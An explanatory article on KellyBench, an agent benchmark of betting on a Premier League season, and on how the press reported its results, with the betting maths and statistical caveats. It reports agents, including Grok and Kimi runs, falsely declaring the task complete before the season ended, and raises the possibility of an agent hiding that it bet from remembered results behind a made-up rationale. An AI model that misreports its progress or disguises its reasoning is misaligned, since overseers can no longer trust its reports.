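# How the press reported KellyBench, and whether its results show that AI fails at changing, long-running tasks

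## What is KellyBench, and how does an AI agent bet in it?

KellyBench tests AI agents, which are language models that use software tools over many steps without a person directing each one. The agent starts with a sum of money, bets on every matchday of the 2023–24 season in the Premier League, the top division of English football, and tries to finish with as much money as it can. General Reasoning, a London start-up, released the test in April 2026, and every model it tried lost money on average.

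Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026), which carried a Financial Times report, treated the losses as a sign that AI is improving fast at tasks such as writing software but is still weak at other kinds of human problem. Webull's *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*, a repost of a Benzinga article, added that some of the hype about autonomous AI "may be getting ahead of reality". Both articles rely on the static-versus-dynamic framing, the idea that AI models do well on fixed, well-specified tasks and badly on long tasks in a changing world. If this is right, a model's programming record is a poor guide for anyone deciding whether to let it manage a fund or a supply chain.

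According to the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, General Reasoning was founded in 2025 and builds infrastructure for training and testing agents on long tasks. Its chief executive, Ross Taylor, worked in quantitative finance and sports betting before leading reasoning research at Meta AI, according to a conference profile, AI Engineer's *Ross Taylor*. The company hosts KellyBench on its own platform, OpenReward. GR Inc's *openreward 0.1.125* (2026), the page for the platform's software kit, describes OpenReward as a place to build, host and train on environments for reinforcement learning. In this method, a model practises a task and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high numerical reward. OpenReward had more than 330 environments when it opened in public beta, by the company's count in AI Engineer's *General Reasoning*.

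So the company has a commercial interest in the view that models need more practice in settings like this one. That interest could hardly affect the scoring, since an agent's final balance depends on real odds and real results. It could more easily influence the choice of season, odds, and software around the model.

The press covered the first report, from early April, which included eight models with three runs each. A run is one complete attempt at the season. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026), the revised paper of 30 April, gives the full design and results for five models with five runs each.

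### A matchday, step by step

A matchday in KellyBench is any date with at least one Premier League fixture. The 2023–24 season has 120 matchdays, and the agent goes through the same cycle on each.

The agent first looks up the day's fixtures and their closing odds, the last odds bookmakers offered before kick-off. The odds come from Bet365, or from Gamebookers or Interwetten if Bet365 has none.

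The agent then works in a sandbox, an isolated computer with four processors, 16 GB of memory and the usual Python libraries for statistics. There it reads data files, writes code and trains its own statistical models to predict matches. Most of this work tends to come early. In one run the agent, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.4, made roughly 160 tool calls before its first bet. Later in the season an agent may need only one command, which runs a finished script on the new fixtures.

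The agent can then place five types of bet on each match: home win, draw, away win, more than 2.5 goals in total, or fewer than 2.5. It can place several bets on one match and stake any amount up to its whole bankroll, the money it has to bet with. It must place at least one bet per matchday, because General Reasoning wanted agents to work at forecasting and not avoid betting all season. A one-penny bet satisfies the rule, so an agent that sees nothing worth backing can still protect its money.

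Finally, the agent asks for the next matchday. The software settles the bets using the real scores, pays out the winning ones, and puts the new results and player statistics in a folder. The agent can use this data to retrain its forecasting model, but it doesn't have to.

Over a season this adds up to between 500 and 1,000 tool calls and up to about 1.7 million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. To handle that much text, General Reasoning ran the models in ReSum, a harness that condenses the earlier history into summaries. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory. One run of a model like GPT-5.4 costs around $2,000, which helps explain why the paper has only five runs per model and a single season.

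The agent starts with match records going back to the 1993–94 season. These include half-time scores from 1995–96 onwards; shots, fouls, corners, cards and the referee's name from 2000–01; and bookmakers' odds from 2002–03. The agent also has player records from 2008 onwards, which cover the major European leagues, England's second division and the cup competitions. They include line-ups, minutes played, tackles and, where available, expected goals, a statistic that estimates how likely each shot was to go in.

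The updates matter because football is non-stationary, meaning that its underlying patterns change and old data can mislead. Grady and colleagues give the example of home advantage, which weakened when pandemic restrictions kept crowds out of the grounds in 2020. Scoring also rose in the test season, to 3.28 goals a match from a historical average of 2.67, which was enough to change the value of every bet on the number of goals.

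General Reasoning also offers three older seasons (2000–01, 2010–11 and 2020–21) for training. All the published results come from the 2023–24 season, which the agent starts with £220. The paper rescales this starting amount to £100,000 for display.

### What stops an agent from remembering the scores?

Every tested model's training data extends past the end of the 2023–24 season, so a model may already know who won. The sandbox has no internet connection, and an agent that tries to reach the network three times is disqualified and loses its bankroll. General Reasoning's only defence against betting from memory is to tell agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not to bet on intuition. It threatens to ban any agent that disobeys and wipe out its bankroll.

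One GPT-5.4 run shows how heavily KellyBench depends on agents following instructions. The agent wrote that it knew Manchester City had won 3–0 at Burnley, then that it had to rely on a model, and it bet as the model recommended. Grady and colleagues found no cheating in the transcripts, but they concede that a future agent could choose a rule because it fits the remembered results and give some other reason. Remembered scores would raise an agent's returns, so they cannot explain the losses reported in the headlines.

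### Odds and the bookmaker's margin

Decimal odds are the number of pounds a winning £1 bet returns, including the stake. At odds of 2.00, a winning £1 bet returns £2, a profit of £1. Dividing 1 by the odds gives the implied probability, which is how often the bet must win to break even in the long run. Odds of 2.00 imply a probability of 50%, and odds of 8.00 imply 12.5%.

The probabilities implied by a bookmaker's odds on all the outcomes of a match add up to more than 100%. The excess is the bookmaker's margin, which is about 5.3% in KellyBench. Margins in the available data ranged from 2% to 7%, and General Reasoning took odds from the middle of that range.

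Suppose an event has a true chance of 50%, so fair odds would be 2.00. A bookmaker who spreads a 5.3% margin evenly over both sides raises each implied probability to 52.65% and offers odds of about 1.90. Someone who bets on such events at random gets back, on average, 95p for every pound staked. To profit at those odds, a bettor has to find events whose true chance is above about 52.7%.

To profit, a bettor therefore needs a more accurate probability than the one implied by the odds. This advantage is called an edge, and it has to be large enough to cover the margin. A bettor who agrees exactly with the market will often be right about who wins but will still lose the margin.

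### How much to stake: the Kelly criterion

Finding a good bet leaves the size of the stake open. A bettor who stakes everything each time faces ruin, the loss of the whole bankroll, at the first defeat. One who stakes pennies gains almost nothing from being right. In 1956 John L. Kelly Jr. worked out which share of the bankroll makes it grow fastest in the long run, and the test takes its name from this rule, the Kelly criterion:

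f = (rp − (1 − p)) / r

Here p is the probability of winning, r is the profit on a winning £1 bet (the decimal odds minus 1), and f is the share of the bankroll to stake.

If a bettor with £100,000 thinks an outcome has a 55% chance and the odds are 1.90, then r is 0.90 and f = (0.90 × 0.55 − 0.45) / 0.90 = 0.05. The bettor stakes 5% of the bankroll, or £5,000. If the bettor thought the chance was 50%, f would be negative, which means no bet.

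The formula's weak point is that it needs the true probability, p, and the bettor has only an estimate. If 55% is correct, staking 5% makes the bankroll grow by about 0.11% per bet in the long run. If the true chance is 52%, the bet has no edge, and the same stake shrinks the bankroll by about 0.17% per bet. Overestimates are common among the bets a bettor actually places, because a forecast that is too high can make a bet seem worth placing when it isn't.

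Professionals therefore bet only a fraction of the formula's stake, often a half or a quarter. In the example, a quarter-Kelly bettor stakes 1.25% of the bankroll. This keeps a little under half of the growth if the estimate is right, and cuts the loss to about 0.02% per bet if the true probability is 52%. Grady and colleagues cite Bill Benter, who used fractional Kelly for this reason in his computer system for betting on Hong Kong horse races. Benter also blended his own probabilities with those implied by the public's bets, which brought his more extreme estimates closer to the market's.

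### How KellyBench scores an agent

After each matchday the software computes a reward, the change in the logarithm of the bankroll:

reward = log(bankroll after settlement / bankroll before betting)

The rewards for a season add up to the logarithm of the ratio of the final bankroll to the initial one. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so halving the bankroll and then doubling it gives a total reward of zero. A large loss lowers the total by far more than a gain of the same size raises it, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, no winnings could make up for losing the whole bankroll. Betting by the Kelly criterion with the true probabilities gives the highest expected reward. The calculation involves no human or AI judge.

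The figures in the headlines are returns in pounds, averaged over a model's runs. One lucky run can raise that average a good deal even when other runs end in ruin, so ranking models by average reward instead could put them in a different order.

The paper uses log loss to judge forecasts separately from stakes, which neither of these measures does. The score for each match is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result, with the minus sign dropped. A forecaster who gave that result 90% scores 0.11, one who gave it 50% scores 0.69, and one who gave it 10% scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the score most. Log loss is the average of these scores over many matches, and lower is better.

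Giving home win, draw and away win a one-third chance each would produce a log loss of 1.10. In one GPT-5.4 run, the agent reported a log loss of 0.974 for its own model and 0.971 for the closing odds. Even the bookmakers' odds are only modestly better than a blind guess, which suggests that football is hard to predict. The agent's model was almost as accurate as the odds, but that is not enough to make a profit.

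Log loss also has a direct link to money. Imagine odds with no margin, and a bettor who spreads the whole bankroll over the possible results of a match in proportion to their own probabilities. Write t for the true probability of each result, p for the bettor's and q for the market's. A result that occurs multiplies the bankroll by p/q, so the expected growth is

growth = Σ t × log(p/q) = the market's expected log loss − the bettor's expected log loss

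with the sum running over the possible results. The bankroll grows if the bettor's forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's, and shrinks if they are further away. With a margin in the odds, slightly closer is not enough.

Grady and colleagues report the gap between each model's log loss and the market's only for the bets the agent placed, which are the cases where it disagreed most with the odds. The gap is likely to look worse on these bets than it would over all the season's matches, though these are also the bets that lost money.

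### Burnley against Manchester City

The season opened on 11 August 2023 with one match, in which Burnley, just promoted from the second division, played at home to the champions, Manchester City. In one run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the agent had already trained a forecasting model on ten seasons of data and written a script to compare its forecasts with the day's odds and size the bets by quarter Kelly.

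| Outcome | Odds | Implied probability | Agent's forecast | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnley win | 8.0 | 12.5% | 40.1% | £17 |
| Draw | 5.5 | 18.2% | 26.9% | £6 |
| Manchester City win | 1.33 | 75.2% | 33.0% | none |
| Under 2.5 goals | 2.2 | 45.5% | 49.5% | £5 |
| Over 2.5 goals | 1.67 | 59.9% | 50.5% | none |

The implied probabilities of the three match results add up to 105.9%, so the bookmaker's margin was slightly higher than usual. By the agent's estimate, a £1 bet on Burnley would return £3.21 on average, an edge of about 220%. The Kelly formula then gives a stake of (7 × 0.401 − 0.599) / 7, or 31.5% of the bankroll. A quarter of this is 7.9%, or £17 of the £220 bankroll. The script calculated each stake as if it were the only bet, although all three bets depended on the same match.

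City won 3–0 and every bet lost. The bankroll fell 12.7% on the first day, from £220 to £192, and the agent received a reward of −0.136. Fractional staking limited the loss, since full Kelly on the same forecasts would have risked about half of the bankroll.

The agent's model gave City a one-in-three chance, so one defeat does not prove the forecast wrong. The bookmakers' odds are stronger evidence that it was. Bookmakers and their customers watch Premier League matches closely, and when a new statistical model more than triples their estimate for a promoted club against the champions, by far the most likely explanation is an error in the model. The agent placed the bets without raising that possibility. In other runs, Opus 4.6 noticed that a forecast for a promoted club was implausible but followed it anyway, reasoning that it was supposed to follow its model. The instruction against betting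 on intuition may have encouraged this, although the agent was still free to write a better rule.

After the loss, the agent in this run reviewed its code and concluded that home teams' usual winning rate had dominated the forecasts. It then rebuilt the model so that its probabilities were closer to the bookmakers' odds.

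## What did the Financial Times, Ars Technica, Benzinga and others report?

The Financial Times brought KellyBench into the news with a report by Tim Bradshaw, published around 10 April 2026. Ars Technica republished it on 11 April with a headline that named Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, ran a version in Spanish, so all three outlets carried the same reporting.

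Other outlets wrote their own text but drew on the article. AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, published a short summary and credited the Financial Times. Decrypt, a news site that mainly covers cryptocurrency, used a quotation from the newspaper in its own longer article, which at least one smaller site then rewrote. The main exception is the financial news site Benzinga. Its article didn't mention the Financial Times, and it included a quotation and a description of the scoring rubric that probably came directly from General Reasoning's first report. The online broker Webull reposted Benzinga's article.

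### The figures in the Financial Times

AI Directory repeats the newspaper's main figures. Of the eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 had the smallest average loss over its three runs, at 11%, while GPT-5.4 lost 13.6%. Grok 4.20 "lost everything". Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made a 33.7% profit in one run and finished another with nothing.

Gemini's result is the best guide to how far the others can be trusted. With the same fixtures and data, the model increased its bankroll by a third in one run and went bankrupt in another. Given that much variation, a gap of 2.6 percentage points between Claude and GPT-5.4 is far too small to rank them after three runs each. Their order reversed when General Reasoning raised the number of runs to five.

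AI Directory also gave each agent's starting money as £100,000, the scaled-up figure, rather than the real £220. The percentages are the same either way, but an 11% loss sounds more dramatic as £11,000 than as about £24.

The summary left out half of the models. AI Directory named four, all from large American companies, and Benzinga named only Claude and Grok. Grady and colleagues list the four omitted models as GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5, both from Chinese companies; Trinity, from the American start-up Arcee; and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models. These also lost money, so naming them would not have changed the main claim, but it would have shown that the test covered more than the best-known laboratories.

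AI Directory ended by comparing AI to a student who does well on a quiz but falls behind in a long course. It said AI has difficulty with jobs that involve many decisions over time, "with new information and surprises". This combines two explanations, since a student can fall behind because a course is long or because its content keeps changing. The researchers Benzinga quoted also combined them, saying that models struggle to "behave coherently over long time horizons" and often fail to adapt "as the world changes". Neither outlet asked which one caused the agents' losses.

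### What Ross Taylor said, and what the coverage made of it

Ross Taylor, General Reasoning's chief executive, told the Financial Times that most benchmarks use "very static environments", according to Decrypt. If so, high scores on them are little guide to how well a model would cope with a changing world. But a shortage of dynamic tests is not evidence that models fail at changing tasks. That claim needs results from dynamic tests, and the coverage relied on KellyBench to provide them.

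An outlet that described the losses as a limit on AI in a changing world was repeating the company's own interpretation. Grady and colleagues first suggest cautiously that models face "a potential capability gap" when they train in static environments and then have to act in dynamic ones. In their conclusion they go much further, calling existing models "extremely competent at procedural tasks" and presenting the gap between analysis and execution that KellyBench measures as the one that matters for real-world use of AI agents.

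General Reasoning has a commercial interest in Taylor's point about benchmarks. It hosts test environments and now offers BackSearch, which AI Engineer describes as a preview service for searching frozen archives of news and American company filings. A developer picks a cutoff date and the service returns pages as they were on that date, so an agent can practise forecasting or trading on past events without seeing what happened next. Customers pay for each successful search. This doesn't make Taylor's point wrong, and many researchers with no such interest would agree with it. But Benzinga and AI Directory quoted nobody outside General Reasoning, and neither told readers that the firm earns money from environments and data for tests like KellyBench.

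### How Benzinga got from football to chip stocks

Benzinga's article has no date in the repost, but it describes KellyBench as released "this week", so it appeared close to the Financial Times report and possibly before it. The headline, *AI Can Code, But It Can't Bet*, goes on to describe top models as "going broke", but the model that Benzinga ranked first still had 89% of its money at the end. The article also contains no evidence about how well AI writes code. Benzinga took that half of the static-versus-dynamic framing as common knowledge.

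Benzinga first reports the scores, a loss of 11% for Claude and nearly 90% for Grok. It then reports that General Reasoning graded the agents' strategies on a 44-point rubric, written with help from quantitative betting experts, and that no model earned more than a third of the points. (The rubric in the revised paper has 52 points.) The only other detail Benzinga includes from the test is the researchers' remark about long time horizons.

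Benzinga also reports that technology companies laid off nearly 80,000 workers in the first quarter of 2026, with almost half of the cuts attributed to AI, but it gives no source for these numbers. It names Amazon, the payments company Block, and Meta among the employers that have justified cuts by citing efficiency gains from AI. Benzinga infers that if the best models cannot manage a season of football betting, such claims "may be running ahead" of what the technology can do.

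Benzinga also discussed the Citrini scenario, named after an investment research firm, in which AI agents replace white-collar workers so quickly that borrowers default, prices fall and each problem makes the other worse. It reasoned that the scenario requires AI to make financial decisions on its own, and that models which fail in a betting market are further from doing this than many people assume. That conclusion depends on a betting market being an easier version of the same task, which the article implies but doesn't state.

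Benzinga gauged these possibilities using prices on Kalshi and Polymarket, where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A contract's price can be read as a rough probability of the event. Traders on Kalshi put the Citrini scenario at about 23%, in a market with more than $25 million of trading. A Polymarket contract on whether the AI bubble would burst by the end of 2026 stood at 20%, with $2.5 million traded. Benzinga suggested that the second figure could prove too low if models stopped improving.

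These contracts concern nearly opposite events. The Citrini scenario requires AI to work extremely well, while an AI bubble would most likely burst because AI disappointed investors. Evidence that agents are weak should therefore make the Citrini scenario less likely and a burst bubble more likely. Benzinga made this distinction when it discussed the contracts' prices, but when it turned to the stock market it merged the two events in the phrase "Citrini-style AI bubble scenario".

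Benzinga named the shares of Nvidia, ASML and Broadcom, which make chips or the machines that produce them. All three companies appear in the criteria Polymarket uses to decide whether an AI downturn has happened. Benzinga wrote that KellyBench "won't move those stocks today" and that the result pointed to a slower spread of AI rather than sudden disruption. The article ends more cautiously than its headline, and Webull, a share-trading platform, added a disclaimer that the piece was the author's opinion and not investment advice.

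Whether weak betting results can support conclusions about office work depends on how alike the two are, which Benzinga did not discuss.

### Copies of copies

Decrypt had published its article by 15 April, when CryptoInc's *Beat Sports Betting Market Models* (2026) credited it as a source. CryptoInc describes its news as "AI-curated", and the headline appears to be a question missing its first few words. The introduction turns a report about eight models losing money into encouragement to bet, telling readers that they can beat these models "with the right strategy".

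A day later, crypto.jobs' *AI Models Fail Sports Betting Test* (2026) presented KellyBench as the organisation that ran the experiment and listed GPT-4 among the models. It described the test as "applying consistent strategies across all platforms", but each agent had to devise its own strategy. It also said that no model could make a profit. This is true of the averages, but Gemini 3.1 Pro made a profit of a third in one of its runs.

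The website gentic.news, which labels its article as AI-generated, credits Rohan Paul, who posts about AI research on social media. It too names GPT-4 among the models tested, along with Claude 3, but General Reasoning tested models that were current in spring 2026. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and Anthropic released Claude 3 a year later, so a reader who believed the article could reasonably dismiss the result as out of date.

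The same article made the broadest claim in any of this coverage, that the losses contradict the idea that scaling (training larger models on more data) will make AI superhuman in every field. It also contrasted areas with clear rules, such as code and logic puzzles, with "messy" real-world systems. This repeats the static-versus-dynamic framing, but as a general law about AI. AI Directory had written only that today's AI "can struggle" with long jobs, and Benzinga only that the hype "may be" ahead of the facts.

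The revised paper of 30 April led to at least one more account, an unsigned digest on the site Clauday. Its writer grouped KellyBench with two other recent papers, *Synthetic Computers at Scale* and *Claw-Eval-Live*, and concluded that all three had found "the same wall" between procedural tasks and long tasks in a changing world. The writer also called KellyBench the first evaluation paper to express the weakness of agents as a financial loss. That seems doubtful, because KellyBench cites earlier work that includes StockBench, a 2025 test that scores language models on their returns from several months of simulated share trading. The writer also said, wrongly, that no model had built a machine-learning pipeline. Most of the agents built one, but they had problems with its forecasts and with how they used them.

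Few people may have seen these pages. CryptoInc's counter showed no views about 14 hours after publication, and crypto.jobs's showed 212. The pages mainly mislead anyone who later searches for KellyBench and takes the number of results as a sign of how many journalists looked into it. The Financial Times and Benzinga did most of the reporting, and Decrypt added some.

### What happened to Grok?

The accounts disagree most about Grok, the model Ars Technica featured in its headline. Benzinga described it as "burning through nearly 90% of its bankroll", then discussed xAI's leadership turnover and its difficulty in catching up with the leading laboratories, which made the score look like a symptom of the company's troubles. AI Directory, following the Financial Times, reported that Grok lost everything. Decrypt reported one bankruptcy and two forfeited runs.

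Decrypt's version matches the research. Grady and colleagues write that one of Grok's three runs ended in bankruptcy. In the other two, the agent got stuck in loops and declared the task complete before the season ended. They left Grok out of the revised paper's main results for this reason.

The other two versions may reflect different ways of counting an unfinished run. If a forfeit counts as a total loss, all three runs score −100%, and Grok lost everything. If it counts as whatever money remained when the agent stopped, the average could be higher. For the average to be −90% with one run at −100%, the other two runs would need to have lost about 85% each before they stopped. This is possible, but nothing in the revised paper confirms it, and Benzinga may have misread a chart.

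The three versions describe different failures. A 90% loss suggests an agent that bet through the season and chose badly, while two forfeits in three runs suggest one that could not keep track of whether the season was over. Only one of Grok's runs ended because of its bets, so Grok, the model in the headline, provides less evidence about betting than most of the other models.

### What the accounts left out

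The facts missing from AI Directory's summary may have been in the newspaper article it summarizes, since a few hundred words can't include everything. Benzinga's article was longer and had room for more detail. The table compares both with the facts a reader would need to interpret the losses.

| Information | Webull (Benzinga's article) | AI Directory |
|---|---|---|
| Bookmaker's margin of about 5.3% | Left out | Left out |
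| Number of runs | Left out | Three per model |
| Differences between runs of one model | Left out | One example, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| How people did at the same task | Left out | Models "systematically underperform" humans; no figures |
| Difficulty of beating Premier League odds | Left out | Left out |
| Reliance on a single season | Mentions one season, but not as a limit | Mentions one season, but not as a limit |
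| Match results in the models' training data | Left out | Mentions only that agents had no internet access |
| Possible effect of the harness | Left out | Left out |
| Review by outside experts | Left out | Notes that none had taken place |

Most of these rows correspond to limits that Grady and colleagues acknowledge themselves. They describe the Premier League betting market as one of the most efficient in the world, meaning that its odds already reflect nearly all available information. They also list data that the agents lacked, including player-tracking data, details of corners and other set pieces, and late injury news, which closing odds may already reflect. They acknowledge that using a single season limits the conclusions, that odds with a smaller margin would have made a profit easier, and that a harness with several cooperating agents might have done better.

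That list comes from the revised paper, which appeared nearly three weeks after the Financial Times report, and the first version may have contained less of it. But the number of runs and the comparison with people were available in early April, since AI Directory mentioned both, and Benzinga left them out.

Of the omitted details, the comparison with people would have helped readers most. General Reasoning gave the task to two people, each with a week to build a forecasting model. In the revised paper, the one with football modelling experience made a profit of 5.1%, and the other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Without these results, readers cannot tell whether a loss of 11% is unusually bad or roughly what any newcomer to the market should expect.

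Benzinga left out the margin and the efficiency of the market, which would have made the losses look more forgivable. It also left out the human results and the possibility that the agents remembered the scores and still lost, which would have made the losses look worse. A journalist who wanted to make AI look bad would have included those last two, so it seems more likely that Benzinga was short of space or time, or was focused on the stock market, than that it set out to slant the story.

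## What did the models score, and what changed after the headlines?

The revised paper of 30 April ranked GPT-5.4 ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 and dropped Grok 4.20, the model in the headlines. Every model still lost money on average, so the main finding didn't change.

The table compares the two versions. The figures for the first report come from AI Directory's repetition of the Financial Times, which gave exact averages for only some of the models.

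| Model | First report, average of 3 runs | Revised paper, average of 5 runs | Best of 5 | Worst of 5 | Runs ending in ruin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −13.6% | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11% | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% | 0 |
| GLM-5 | a loss | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | a loss | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% | 3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | a loss | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% | 2 |
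| Grok 4.20 | "lost everything" | dropped | – | – | – |
| Arcee Trinity | a loss | dropped | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | a loss | dropped | – | – | – |

Only three of the 25 runs in the revised paper made a profit, and six ended in bankruptcy. Runs of the same model could also differ widely, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 33.7% in one run, lost 63.6% in another and went bankrupt in the other three. Kimi K2.5 has a worse average than Gemini but went bankrupt less often, and Gemini would come last if the models were ranked by their median run.

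### Why Grok and two other models disappeared

Grady and colleagues say they left out models that could not reliably complete the season. Grok had forfeited two of its three runs. Trinity had placed no bets in two of its three runs because it failed to find the betting tools or call them correctly. The software doesn't move on until an agent has placed a bet, so those Trinity runs can't have got past the first matchday.

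The reason for dropping Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is less clear. Grady and colleagues describe specific failures for Grok and Trinity but none for Flash Lite.

An unfinished season is hard to score because an agent that never bets still has its £220. If those two Trinity runs counted as returns of 0%, the model would average −33% at worst and rank above GLM-5, which did place bets. If they counted as total losses, Trinity would be near the bottom. Neither figure would measure how well Trinity bets, so leaving it out was reasonable.

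The distinction between the models General Reasoning kept and those it dropped is not clear-cut, though. In 8 of the 25 remaining runs, the agent declared the task complete before the season ended. One Kimi K2.5 run did this 39 times. If General Reasoning had dropped Kimi too, the worst average in the paper would be Gemini's −66%.

Benzinga's article, which Webull reposted, said that Grok "fared worst". Grok went bankrupt in the only run it didn't forfeit. Bankruptcy was also the most common result for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Grok's bankruptcy doesn't show that it bets worse than the other models.

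Kimi K2.5 now has the lowest score, and its average loss of 89.6% is close to the "nearly 90%" that Benzinga reported for Grok. Benzinga may have attributed Kimi's figure to Grok by mistake. But its article came out before the five-run average, so the match could also be a coincidence.

### What the extra runs added

Gemini 3.1 Pro's best run made a profit of 33.7% in both versions, so General Reasoning seems to have kept the first three runs of each model and added two more. If so, the published averages are enough to work out the results of the two leading models' new runs.

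The two runs added after the first three were GPT-5.4's best and worst. The first three averaged −13.6%, which adds up to −40.8 percentage points. All five averaged −7.9%, which adds up to about −39.7, so the two new runs must add up to roughly +1. One of them must be the 34.1% profit. If it had been among the first three, the other two would have lost an average of about 37%, and no GPT-5.4 run lost more than 32.9%. The other new run must then have lost about 33%, which matches the model's worst result.

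The same thing happened with Opus 4.6. Grady and colleagues give returns for four of its five runs: +21.5%, −0.3%, −13.8% and −44.7%. The five-run average implies that the fifth lost about 19%. The first report gave an average of −11% for three runs, which matches only the runs that lost 0.3%, 13.8% and about 19%, so the two new runs were again the best and the worst.

The first report was based on three losses for Opus 4.6, all within 19 percentage points of each other. Two more runs barely moved the average but widened the range to 66 points, so the model was much less steady than it had looked in the first three runs.

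They had also made profits look rarer. Of the 15 original runs by the five models that stayed in the paper, only Gemini's made money, compared with two of the ten new runs.

### Aston Villa at 10.0

GPT-5.4's best run, which moved it into first place, depended on a single football match. The agent staked 8% of its bankroll on each bet. At its peak it had £496, more than double the £220 it started with, but it also lost ten bets in a row in March and April. An £8.64 bet on Arsenal's match against Aston Villa, at odds of 10.0, saved the run by returning £86.40. Arsenal were at home, so odds that long must have been for a Villa win.

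If £8.64 was 8% of the bankroll, the agent had about £108 left. The win raised that to about £186, and the agent finished the season with £295.

Without the win, it would have had about £99. If it had then staked the same percentages and had the same results for the rest of the season, it would have finished with about £158, a loss of 28%. GPT-5.4's average over the five runs would then have been about −20%, well behind Opus 4.6.

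It would be unfair to treat −20% as the model's true score, because every betting record contains both lucky wins and unlucky losses, and that figure removes only a lucky win. But the order of the top two models depended on the Villa result, which had at most a one-in-ten chance according to the odds.

Other runs were far ahead at some point and then lost most of their money. One GLM-5 run reached £464 after several bets on underdogs won, but it kept backing underdogs over the last fifteen matchdays and finished with £155. A Kimi K2.5 run went from £374 to £25. If the season had ended in a different month, some of the losses in the table would have been profits.

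### Is GPT-5.4 really ahead of Claude Opus 4.6?

GPT-5.4 also leads on the logarithmic reward that the agents were meant to maximise. Averaging this reward over the five runs and converting it back to a percentage gives a loss of 10% or 11% for GPT-5.4 and 14% for Opus 4.6. The other three models can't be compared this way because a single bankruptcy makes the average minus infinity.

Five runs per model are too few to show that this lead is more than luck. Grady and colleagues compared every pair of models with a Mann–Whitney U test, which pools two models' matchday returns from all their runs, ranks them, and checks whether one model's returns tend to rank higher. The resulting p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models did not really differ. Five models make ten pairs, which gives ten chances of a fluke, so the researchers adjusted the p-values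 upwards.

For GPT-5.4 against Opus 4.6 the p-value is 0.209, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. Five of the ten pairs do fall below the threshold:

- Opus 4.6 did better than GLM-5 (0.010), and better than Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 (both below 0.001).
- GPT-5.4 did better than Gemini 3.1 Pro (below 0.001) and Kimi K2.5 (0.002).

GPT-5.4's lead over GLM-5 just misses, at 0.057. The tests found no significant differences among GLM-5, Gemini and Kimi.

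Even these results are less certain than they look. Five runs of 120 matchdays give up to 600 returns for each model, but those returns are far from independent. All the runs cover the same matches, so one surprising score can hurt many runs on the same day. Grady and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that pooling the returns may overstate significance. Returns within a run are also related, since an agent with a bad forecasting model may repeat the same mistake all season.

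Using only the final return of each run avoids the second problem. For Opus 4.6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same test on five final returns each gives a p-value of about 0.14, even before adjusting for multiple comparisons, compared with less than 0.001 in the pooled version. The p-value is higher because Gemini's one profitable run beat every Opus run.

There is stronger evidence that Kimi K2.5 is worse than the two leaders, because each leader's worst run beat Kimi's best. But with five runs per model, even when every run of one model beats every run of the other, the p-value is 0.008, or about 0.08 after adjusting for ten comparisons. No pair of models could have passed the threshold on final returns alone, which may be why the researchers pooled the matchdays.

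The test also gives little weight to how much money was won or lost. A huge win on Aston Villa counts only as one of the highest-ranked days, even though it changed the outcome of a whole season.

Forecast accuracy depends less on a few large wins, and the two leaders were equally accurate. Each had a log loss 0.016 worse than the market's on the bets it placed. The fairest reading of all these figures is that the two tied for first place.

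### How often would Claude Opus 4.6 make a profit?

Grady and colleagues also estimated how much luck could change the result for Opus 4.6. They used a hierarchical bootstrap, which simulates a season by picking one of the model's five runs at random and then drawing returns at random from that run's matchdays. About 33% of the 50,000 simulated seasons ended in profit.

In reality, only one run in five made a profit. The simulated share is higher partly because one of the other runs lost just 0.3%. Redrawing that run's good and bad days should produce a profit almost half the time.

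The 33% is a rough figure because it comes from only five runs, and one or two more could change it noticeably. It also covers only the 2023–24 season. The simulations rearrange what happened that season, so they can't show how Opus 4.6 would do in a year with fewer goals or different upsets. They do show that a profitable season from this model would be weak evidence that it can beat the bookmakers.

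In a smaller experiment, General Reasoning let Opus 4.6 read the expert rubric for grading strategies. The model lost 0.7% on average over three runs, about ten percentage points better than usual. The rubric may well have helped, but three runs are too few to be sure, because the model's ordinary runs ranged from a 44.7% loss to a 21.5% profit.

### Slips in the revised paper

The revised paper contradicts itself in several places, and some of the errors seem to be left over from the first report. According to its appendix, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best single run of any model, a gain of 33.7%, but GPT-5.4's best run gained 34.1%. The claim would have been true before General Reasoning added the extra runs.

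The appendix also says that Opus 4.6's best run was the one that began with the losing bets on Burnley, and gives its return as −0.2%. Elsewhere the paper gives that run's return as −0.3% and says the best run was the one with the 21.5% profit. The Burnley run does seem to have been the best of the original three. Its bankroll fell as low as £135 before recovering to £219.

Another error in the appendix has no such explanation. It calls Opus 4.6 the only model to avoid ruin in all five runs, but GPT-5.4 did too, as the main text says. The appendix also calls Opus 4.6 the most consistent performer, but its results spanned 66 percentage points, almost the same as GPT-5.4's 67. Kimi K2.5's results spanned only 22, though all of Kimi's runs ended in heavy losses.

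The number of bets is also puzzling. The paper reports that GPT-5.4 placed an average of 115 bets per run, but the season has 120 matchdays and the rules require a bet on each. The count probably leaves out the one-penny bets that agents placed just to move on.

None of these slips changes the average returns. They matter mainly to anyone who quotes the appendix on which model did best.

### Scores since April

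A June 2026 update added newer versions of two of the Chinese models. GLM 5.2 lost about 30%, compared with 51.6% for GLM-5, and Kimi K2.6 lost about 60%, compared with 89.6% for Kimi K2.5.

Kimi's improvement is more convincing than GLM's, because the new version's average loss of 60% is smaller than the older version's loss in any single run. GLM-5's runs ranged from a 14.3% loss to bankruptcy, so the newer version's 30% loss could reflect better luck. Both new models still did much worse than GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did in April.

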